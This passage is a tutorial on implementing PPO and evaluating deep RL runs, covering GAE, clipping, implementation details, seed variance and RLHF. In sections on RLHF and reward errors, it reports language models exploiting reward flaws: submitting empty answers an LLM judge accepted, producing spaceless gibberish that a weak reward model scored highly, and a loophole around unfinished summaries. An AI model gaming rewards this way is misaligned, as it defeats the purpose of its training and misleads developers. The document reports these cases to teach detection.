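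CleanRL can also log every run through an online service, Weights & Biases. The log includes the source code, the settings, the exact command, the versions of other software, the training metrics and videos of the agent. If a learner's agent balances the pole in one run but drops it in a later one, the learner can look up what changed.

### Collecting data and estimating advantages

In each cycle, PPO collects data with the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action, updates the networks several times on that data, and then discards the data. In the Atari version, eight copies of the game run for 128 steps each, which gives 1,024 steps. The program makes four passes over these steps. In each pass, it shuffles them into four *minibatches* of 256 and makes one update on each, for a total of 16 updates per cycle. A run of ten million steps takes about 9,800 cycles.

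Collecting experience in fixed-length segments limits how much memory the program needs. Beginners often collect one whole episode at a time instead, which works for CartPole, but an episode of some games can last 100,000 steps and use up the computer's memory. Most fixed-length segments stop in the middle of an episode, so the program uses the critic's estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards it hasn't seen.

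The usual way to turn these data into advantages is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, use this version:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ (delta) is the TD error from Sutton and Barto's chapter 6, and Â is the estimated advantage. The sum runs to the end of the segment or episode, whichever comes first. The setting λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later TD errors get. Programs usually calculate the sum backward, because each advantage equals its TD error plus γλ times the next advantage.

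Suppose a three-step episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's values for the three states are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. With γ = 1, the TD errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With λ = 0, the second action gets a negative advantage only because the critic gave a lower value to the state that followed it. If the critic was wrong, PPO will discourage a good action. With λ = 1, each advantage is the final outcome minus the critic's prediction, so errors in later predictions don't affect it, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Most PPO programs use a λ of about 0.95.

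The program has to cut the sum off when an episode ends. OpenAI's code has a small error here. CartPole stops after 500 steps, however well the agent is doing, and the code treats this like a fall, after which there is no more reward. If the pole would have stayed up forever, the discounted future reward at that point is 100 with γ = 0.99.

### The ratio and the clip

PPO makes several updates on the same data, so after the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that collected the data. To correct for this, PPO calculates the *probability ratio* for each action, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If an action's probability has gone from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.2.

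Multiplying the advantage by the ratio gives an objective whose gradient, at a ratio of 1, is the same as the policy gradient that Spinning Up derives. But with nothing to restrain it, a program could keep raising the ratio of any action that happened to turn out well. PPO therefore uses this objective:

L = min(ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε (epsilon) with 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. These are the four cases in which the ratio has moved outside the limits:

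| Ratio | Advantage | Without clip | With clip | Objective (the lower one) | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Makes the action less likely |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Makes the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

In the first row, a good action is already 50% more likely than before. The objective stays at 2.4 if the ratio rises further, so this sample's gradient is zero. In the second row, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps because updates for other states changed the same network weights. The objective is −3.0 and still changes with the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero and the next update can make the action less likely again. If the code clipped the ratio but didn't take the minimum, the objective in this row would be −2.4 with zero gradient, and this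 sample would not help correct the mistake.

The clip removes the incentive to push the ratio past the limits, but the ratio can still exceed them. At the start of each cycle every ratio is 1, so the first update isn't clipped and can be as large as the learning rate allows. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the largest ratio during training on a simulated humanoid and found that it regularly exceeded the limit.

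Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best version with a penalty on policy change instead of a clip averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

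### The complete update

Two more terms complete the update. The critic learns by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and a target, which is the advantage plus the old prediction. The *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for acting randomly. For two actions, the entropy is about 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. OpenAI multiplies the entropy by 0.01 for Atari, which keeps its effect small, and by 0 for robots, which removes it.

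In PyTorch, the core of the algorithm takes only a few lines:

```python
ratio = (new_logprob - old_logprob).exp()
unclipped = ratio * advantage
clipped = ratio.clamp(0.8, 1.2) * advantage
policy_loss = -torch.min(unclipped, clipped).mean()
value_loss = ((new_value - target) ** 2).mean()
loss = policy_loss + c_value * value_loss - c_entropy * entropy.mean()
```

The minus signs turn PPO's objective, which should be maximized, into a loss for PyTorch to minimize. The program runs these lines on every minibatch. In each pass, it has to shuffle the data and go through all of it, which some beginners' programs don't do. Sampling with replacement instead would miss about 37% of the data in each pass.

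### What the PPO paper left out

A learner who implements only what the 2017 paper describes will probably get worse results than OpenAI did. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) is the fullest guide to what that paper leaves out. Shengyi Huang, who led the work on CleanRL, wrote it with four others for the Blog Track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. It lists 13 details that apply to every task, 9 for Atari, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts, such as pressing two buttons at once.

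OpenAI revised its PPO code several times, so "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" first needed a reference version to copy. On Breakout, the original PPO paper reported a score of about 275, and a version from October 2018 got 114. The last version, from January 2020, got 409 when rerun for the article, which therefore uses it as the reference. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, which closely follow that version, get about 398 and 402. RLlib, another popular library, reported 201.

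To check their own code, they ran it and OpenAI's on three tasks for most categories of detail, with three seeds for each. They compared the losses and other metrics as well as the scores. When two programs gave different results, they ran both with the same seed and looked for the first number that differed, checking the observations first and then the actions. They had once found a bug in their own code this way. The method works well because a silent error has to change some earlier number before it affects the score.

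Some details have clear reasons. An Atari agent sees the last four frames together because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The program also divides each pixel's brightness by 255. Without that step, the authors saw the policy change enormously in the first update. Other details may be accidents. The code presses the fire button at the start of some games, and according to people the authors asked, nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knows where this step came from.

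### How much the details matter

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether PPO's success came from the clip or from other implementation details. They compared PPO with TRPO, its more complicated predecessor, whose usual code lacks most of those details. They ran both algorithms on three simulated robots, with and without the details, and trained at least 80 agents for each result.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
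|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The implementation details raised PPO's scores by 17–20% and TRPO's by 9–76%. With the details in place, switching from TRPO to PPO raised scores by 8% on Walker2d and 2% on Hopper, but lowered them by 22% on Humanoid. A researcher who compared ordinary PPO with ordinary TRPO would have credited PPO's clipping with gains that came mostly from the implementation details.

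Engstrom's group also ran PPO with the implementation details but without the clip. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and they conclude that it often matches standard PPO. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 13% lower. These results seem to contradict the −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues got without a clip. Learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Schulman's group kept the other settings fixed, while Engstrom's group searched for good ones and found that the best learning rates without a clip were about five to eight times lower than with it. A lower learning rate makes each policy update smaller, which reduces the need for a clip.

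Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues ran a much larger study at Google, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Changing one choice at a time could mislead because the best setting for one may depend on another, such as the learning rate on the minibatch size. Changing everything at random produced agents that barely learned. So they sorted the choices into eight groups and randomly varied the choices in one group at a time, keeping the rest at settings known to work. They trained each combination with three random seeds. For each option, they reported the score that only 5% of the combinations with that option beat, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 of them.

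These are the details with the most useful evidence from the two studies:

| Detail | What the program does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small final layer | Starts the policy's last layer with very small weights, so that early actions hardly depend on the observation | Raised the Humanoid score by 66% (Andrychowicz) |
| Observation normalization | Rescales each input using its average and spread so far | Crucial on four of five robots (Andrychowicz) |
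| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the spread of recent returns | Needed for the best scores (Engstrom) |
| Falling learning rate | Makes updates smaller as training goes on | Needed for the best scores (Engstrom) |
| Separate networks | Gives the policy and the critic their own weights | Better on four of five robots (Andrychowicz) |
| Advantage normalization | Rescales the advantages in each minibatch | Little effect (Andrychowicz) |
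| Value clipping | Limits how far the critic's predictions can move | No clear benefit (Engstrom), and harmful at every setting (Andrychowicz) |

The first row surprised Andrychowicz's group because papers rarely mention the initial policy. The last row, on value clipping, is a reason not to copy every detail. CleanRL includes value clipping anyway because it was meant to reproduce OpenAI's results, not improve on them.

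Both studies used only simulated robots, so the percentages may not apply to Atari, let alone to language models. The more general lesson is more reliable: when a paper reports that a new algorithm beats PPO, readers should ask which version of PPO the researchers used and how long they spent tuning it. Engstrom's group also wants researchers to build RL methods in a "modular manner", by which they mean measuring what each part contributes. This doesn't conflict with CleanRL's single-file design, which makes such measurements fairly easy because one can delete a few lines and run the program again.

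### From Atari to language models

Huang later applied the same approach to RLHF. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced a 2020 OpenAI project that trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds for each size, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. It preferred those from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 tended to favor longer summaries.

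The algorithm would look familiar to anyone who has read CleanRL's files:

| Setting | Simulated robots | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Clip ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ for GAE | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| Data per cycle | 2,048 steps | 512 summaries |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 4 |
| Minibatches per pass | 32 | 1 |

Advantage normalization, the decreasing learning rate and value clipping also carried over, although there is evidence from robot tasks against value clipping. The details for handling images and joint angles don't apply here because the input is text.

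Most of the new details arise because the policy is now a large pretrained network and the reward comes from a second network that can be wrong.

- The program turns off *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same text gets a different probability each time, so the ratios aren't 1 even before the first update.
- The critic starts as a copy of the reward model. This probably matters because of GAE. In a 53-token summary, the TD error at the last token counts for only about 7% in the first token's advantage (0.95 to the power of 52), so the early tokens depend heavily on the critic.
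- Each token's reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and only the last token also gets the reward model's score.
- A summary that never produces the end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model learned to score text only at that token.

The fixed score leaves room for reward hacking, because it discourages rambling only if a finished summary would have scored above −1. In one of the published examples, a finished summary from a model that hadn't yet had RL scored −3.4, so the model could have gained by never stopping. The final models did learn to stop, which suggests that the loophole mattered little in practice.

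Adam, the standard method for updating neural networks, has a small constant that keeps it from dividing by zero. The constant seemed trivial on Atari but turned out to matter more for language models. The ICLR Blog Track post listed OpenAI's value, 0.00001, only for completeness. When Huang and two colleagues reproduced OpenAI's first RLHF program in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), they found that PyTorch and TensorFlow use the constant slightly differently. With the same value in both, PyTorch made larger updates early in training. After two passes over the data, PPO had clipped 4.4 times as many ratios with PyTorch's version, and the largest ratio was 1.8 instead of 1.2. The smallest GPT-2 model trained about equally well with either version, but GPT-2 XL, the largest, drifted much further from its starting point with PyTorch's.

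### Is PPO still worth learning in 2026?

PPO is no longer the obvious choice for language models. Lambert writes that many early RLHF projects followed ChatGPT in using it, but researchers later showed that simpler methods also worked. The main reason for moving away from PPO is that it needs more memory. RLHF already requires the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy, and PPO adds a critic that is also a large language model. GRPO needs less memory because it has no critic. Many programs for reasoning models also drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

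Newer algorithms have kept PPO's ratio and clip more often than its critic. GRPO normally uses both the ratio and the clip, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective to propose a replacement for it. Someone who has written PPO can therefore read most newer algorithms as changes to a few lines. Learners who only want to train models on single answers have less need to learn GAE and critics, though these may be more useful for agents that act over many turns.

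### A ladder of tests

RL programs tend to fail silently, so a learner needs tests that a broken program can't pass. The tests below start with environments that take a few lines to write and seconds to run. Each test assumes the earlier ones passed.

| Test | What a correct program does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The first minibatch of a cycle | Every ratio is 1, apart from rounding | Storing the wrong action or probability, or leaving dropout on |
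| One step, one action, reward 1 | The critic's prediction approaches 1 | A critic that doesn't learn |
| Two steps, reward 1 at the end, γ = 0.9 | The critic predicts 0.9 and then 1 | Errors in discounting or at the end of an episode |
| One step, two actions, rewards 1 and 0 | The better action becomes more likely, reaching at most about 60% in the first cycle | A reversed sign, or a clip that does nothing |
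| One step, two observations, each with a different best action | The policy learns both | Ignoring the observation, or mixing up the data while shuffling |
| CartPole | The average score approaches 500 | Most serious errors in longer episodes |
| Breakout | The score reaches about 400 after ten million steps | Missing details for Atari |

You can often identify the bug from the numbers in the toy tests. In the two-step test, a program that doesn't account for the end of the episode will add the value of the next episode's first state. The critic's predictions then climb to about 4.7 and 5.3 instead of 0.9 and 1.

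In the test with two actions, both start at 50%. When the better action reaches 60%, its ratio is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8, so clipping zeroes the policy loss gradient for both. Adam's momentum may still carry the policy slightly past that point. But if the better action reaches 90% in the first cycle, either the clip is broken or the learning rate is far too high. The entropy bonus should be off for this test.

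Many learners stop at CartPole, but it is so easy that an incomplete PPO program can pass it. The ICLR Blog Track post opens with a fictional student who quickly gets PPO working on CartPole and then struggles with Atari and robots. If a program passes CartPole but fails on Breakout, the learner can compare it with CleanRL's Atari file, starting with the 30 or so lines that differ from the CartPole version. Breakout takes about four hours, so it makes sense to try Pong first. The post describes solving Pong in five minutes with fast game software, a 24-core processor and an ordinary gaming graphics card.

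They also recommend watching the approximate KL divergence between the old and new policies during longer runs. It normally stayed below 0.02 for them, and a much higher value usually meant a bug. Learners should also test a change with several seeds before deciding it helped.

People who want to work on language models can skip Breakout, because the Atari details won't help them. A better next step is to reproduce the start of OpenAI's first RLHF run. Hugging Face published the prompts, answers and rewards from that run, along with the metrics after two passes over the data. OpenAI's program clipped about 0.5% of the ratios, so a learner's program that clips 2% probably has the Adam problem.

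The last test is to read the model's output, because a program can pass all the other tests and still produce nonsense. In two of the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues got a higher total reward, which PPO maximizes, than in the others, even after the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these two runs to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and the researchers found sentences with no spaces, beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The reward model seems to have been at fault. In separate tests, reward models of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

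## Why deep RL runs fail, and what learners take from it

People who teach themselves deep RL often hear that they should reproduce a published paper. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes reproducing *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper behind RLHF, in which a reward predictor (an early reward model) learns from people's comparisons of short video clips. Rahtz expected the project to take three months of spare time and thought that estimate was pessimistic, but it took about eight months.

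### Eight months instead of three

Most of the time went into debugging. Getting the program to work on even a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. The worst bug was that Rahtz had normalized the images for the policy but forgotten to do so for the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so finding the cause took a couple of months. The clue was that the agent did much better when its input was the difference between one frame and the next. Rahtz wondered why this helped so much on such a simple task, and realized that subtracting frames removes the background.

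Rahtz missed another bug for several months after dismissing a small, unexplained slowdown in the program. In a third case, fixing a mistake in the reward predictor stopped the agent from learning at all.

Cloud computing cost about $850, partly because Rahtz discovered near the end that every test needed several seeds. A job that had already worked, in which the agent moves a dot to the center of a square, succeeded in only one of three reruns. Training a Pong agent took ten hours and about $5, so trying one idea with three seeds cost $15.

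When a run takes ten hours, testing the first explanation that comes to mind can waste a week. Rahtz learned to run fewer experiments and think longer about each one, and kept a log of the current goal, possible explanations, the question each run was meant to answer, and the results. Before starting a run, Rahtz also asked, "How surprised would I be if this run failed?" If the answer was "not very", there was usually something to fix first.

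Rahtz had wanted to become a better researcher but improved mainly as an engineer, and suspected that writing critical summaries of influential papers would have been more useful. Rahtz's post still helped other learners, including the self-taught programmer who wrote *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels*, who read it alongside Achiam's Spinning Up essay before choosing a next project.

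### Where the trouble comes from

An RL policy learns from data generated by its own actions, so a bad policy produces bad data, whereas a bad supervised model still gets good examples to learn from. Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) describes a run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that the policy first discovered that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that a flip earned a bit more. By then, moving forward upside down would have been a smaller change than learning to get up and run.

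Sparse rewards make this worse. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, and the only reward is 1 for getting them all right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, about 62% of runs will have had at least one success, and the other 38% will have had no reward to learn from. These runs differ only in their seed. With twenty choices instead of ten, only about one run in a thousand would have had a success.

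Bugs are hard to distinguish from bad luck because both can produce a flat curve. Irpan expected to reproduce one algorithm in two or three weeks and took six, even though the algorithm's first author was an intern at the same lab. After fixing the bugs, Irpan trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, one of the easiest tasks available. Only the random seed differed between them, yet three failed to learn. At that 30% failure rate, a learner can conclude very little from one failed run. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only 2.7% of the time, so they suggest a bug or a bad setting.

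Settings can matter even more than seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained PPO with two sizes of policy network, changing no other settings. With two layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored 61 on Hopper and −1,180 on HalfCheetah. Each update moved the larger network's policy about 34 times as far, measured by KL divergence, so the larger network probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter clip.

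### How much can a few runs show?

Henderson and colleagues also trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally treat as strong evidence of a real difference.

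Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much bigger gap than others. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. The warning still applied to most of the field. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep RL papers Henderson's group reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Different versions of the same algorithm disagreed too. These are average scores for TRPO from three code libraries, with the same settings and five seeds each:

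| Code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

This is another reason to ask which version of an algorithm a new method has beaten.

Two years after Irpan's post, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms had dealt with most of the problems. But measuring progress was still difficult. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a researcher with a normal budget might have reported. Papers on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. Agarwal's group found that a reliable median required closer to 50 to 100 runs. Even when one method was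 25% better than another by construction, showing the difference took about 25 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number, and replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean makes much better use of a few runs than the median does. But it isn't well suited to safety research, because the dropped runs may be the important ones. If two of ten agents learn to do something dangerous and score badly as a result, the interquartile mean can leave out both. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would show those two runs.

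### Are language models as unstable?

With language models, we need to distinguish the random seed used in training, which can change what the model learns, from the one used in evaluation, which only changes which answers the finished model gives in a test.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied the second kind. They tested nine finished models 20 times each and found that scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the small number of questions. The 2024 AIME, a competition exam, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Averaging the scores from ten tests would reduce that to about 2.6. Changing the hardware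 also moved some scores by up to 8 points.

They then retested published models, using ten seeds for the small benchmarks. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% from RL. In the retest, the first Open-RS model scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR's gains did hold up. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 exam and 30.3% on the 2025 exam, compared with the starting model's 22.3% in 2025.

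Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that supervised training on worked solutions was more dependable than RL. This comparison is a little unfair to RL, because some of those solutions came from DeepSeek's R1, which had learned to reason through RL. They also tested only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger RL runs at major developers.

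Training seeds seem to matter less for language models than they did for robots. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% across six mathematics benchmarks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds on a coding benchmark was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and as much as one point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Published runs may be more stable than typical ones, since researchers usually repeat a setup only once it works.

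Differences this small can still decide which method wins. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved within one attempt and within 256:

| Training seed | GRPO, 1 attempt | Variant, 1 attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | Variant, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
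| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The main experiment used seed 42, where the variant had its biggest lead over GRPO in both tests. The variant lost to GRPO on the other two seeds when given one attempt but won on all three seeds when given 256, so its advantage with 256 attempts seems more likely to be real.

Seeds matter much more when the reward has a flaw that the model can find. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which a second language model judged each answer as right or wrong. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. A researcher who had run only one seed could easily have missed the problem.

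### Improving on random rewards

A rising score doesn't always mean that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 10% hits the limit at 12%, while a word at 90% never hits it because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare words more than for common ones, and can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already wrote code as part of its reasoning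 in 65% of answers, and random rewards raised that to over 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2, two other model families, often gained nothing from such rewards.

Other researchers dispute this explanation, and some think the model had memorized the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that this training makes the model retrieve memorized answers. Others argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

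*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to prompt wording, so an unsuitable prompt lowers the score before training and makes any later gain look larger. For this reason, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results.

The question was still open in October 2026. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply, even though the rewards carried no information in either case. According to the paper, a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

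Whichever explanation is right, a learner who trains a Qwen model and sees its score rise by 20 points should repeat the run with random rewards before crediting the reward function for the gain. Trying another model family also helps. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### Two programs with the same weights

Training a language model with RL usually involves two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that calculates the updates. They use the same weights but do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This makes data that should be on-policy slightly off-policy, which disturbs PPO's ratios much as dropout does.

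The gap is usually tiny, but it can be very large for a single token. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, describes tokens with a probability above 40% in the generating program and as low as 1% in the training program. The average gap for other tokens in the same text was about 0.1 percentage points. A few of these mismatched tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. Some fixes only delayed the collapse by a few steps, but the developers solved the problem by filtering out the affected data.

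This is the same kind of silent failure that Rahtz lost months to, since both programs run normally and the average gap looks harmless. To catch it, a learner can compare the two probabilities for every token, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does, and look at the largest gaps as well as the average. Reweighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities helps, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the chance of reaching the text before it.

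### Forecasting a run

The best evidence that RL has become more predictable comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after an amount of computing C. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited computing. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 2, which is close to the paper's estimate for its own method, the model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid.

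For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Three separate runs of the method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, and this spread serves as the margin of error when comparing methods.

Fixing the mismatch between the two programs brought one of the biggest improvements. In an early version of the method, calculating the last layer with more precise numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final version, the same fix made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one. Larger batches and longer answers looked worse early on but had higher ceilings, so a learner who compares methods only on short runs may choose the wrong one.

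These forecasts have limits. Khatri and colleagues measured success on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions, and some of their setups became unstable in longer runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts for mathematics are reliable up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but that forecasts for coding and planning are noisier. It also notes that reaching the plateau often takes far more computing than most researchers can afford, so its predicted height is hard to check. These curves also predict only how much reward a model will earn, which leaves open what it will do to earn that reward.

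### Which lessons carry over

Using several seeds is still a good habit, but the right number depends on how rare a failure the learner wants to catch. If 30% of runs go wrong, three runs will all look fine 34% of the time, and ten runs will all look fine 3% of the time. If 5% go wrong, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model 59 times, and a single run that looks fine is weak evidence that a training method is safe.

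Suspicion of rising reward curves is also useful when training language models. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer whose score rose to about 130 while it curled up and flailed, which they could tell only from the video. In a more extreme example from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers rewarded a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% while its reward rose. Gupta and Joshi recommend logging a second, more trustworthy score alongside the training reward.

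The lesson that RL rarely works no longer holds. In 2018, Irpan told anyone who asked that RL couldn't solve their problem, expected to be right at least 70% of the time, and invited them to ask again in a few years. In the same post, he suggested starting with another training method and using RL only for fine-tuning, which turned out to be important. Developers now train language models this way. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a success to reinforce. For the random policy in the ten-choice task above, the chance is 0.8%. When a task is so hard that the starting model almost never succeeds, RL again has too few successes to reinforce.

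A learner can test several of these lessons in one small project by training a Qwen model and a model from another family on short mathematics problems, with correct rewards and with random ones. Three seeds for each combination of model and reward makes twelve runs. Rahtz would advise writing down what each result would mean before starting the first run.

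## Primers written for language models

Someone who had studied only Sutton and Barto, Silver's lectures and Spinning Up couldn't set up that experiment, because none of them explains how to treat a prompt, an answer and a score as an RL problem. Primers for language models start with this explanation, and the main free one is Lambert's RLHF Book.

### What Lambert's book covers

Lambert has a PhD in robotics and built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT came out. The book began as a website about methods that almost nobody had explained in public. One was *rejection sampling*, in which developers generate several answers to a prompt, keep the one that scores highest and train the model to imitate it.

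The print edition of Lambert's post-training textbook has 312 pages. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, the Interconnects newsletter post that launched the book, he estimates that about a quarter of it is RL. That is about 78 pages, nearly all on policy gradients. The other chapters cover the training around RL, including instruction tuning, reward models, preference data, evaluation and shaping a model's character.

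This breadth is useful because RL is now one stage among several. In an approach that became popular in 2026, developers use RL to train specialist models in areas such as coding or mathematics, then combine their skills in a final model. The final model writes answers, and training moves its probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine specialists and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. A student of the older courses would recognize how the specialists were trained but not how their skills were combined.

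The book comes with about 12 hours of free lectures, a small code library with exercises, and a collection of answers from models at different stages of training. Lambert admits the title has become too narrow and is considering a second edition in a few years that would present the book as one on post-training, meaning everything developers do to a language model after pretraining.

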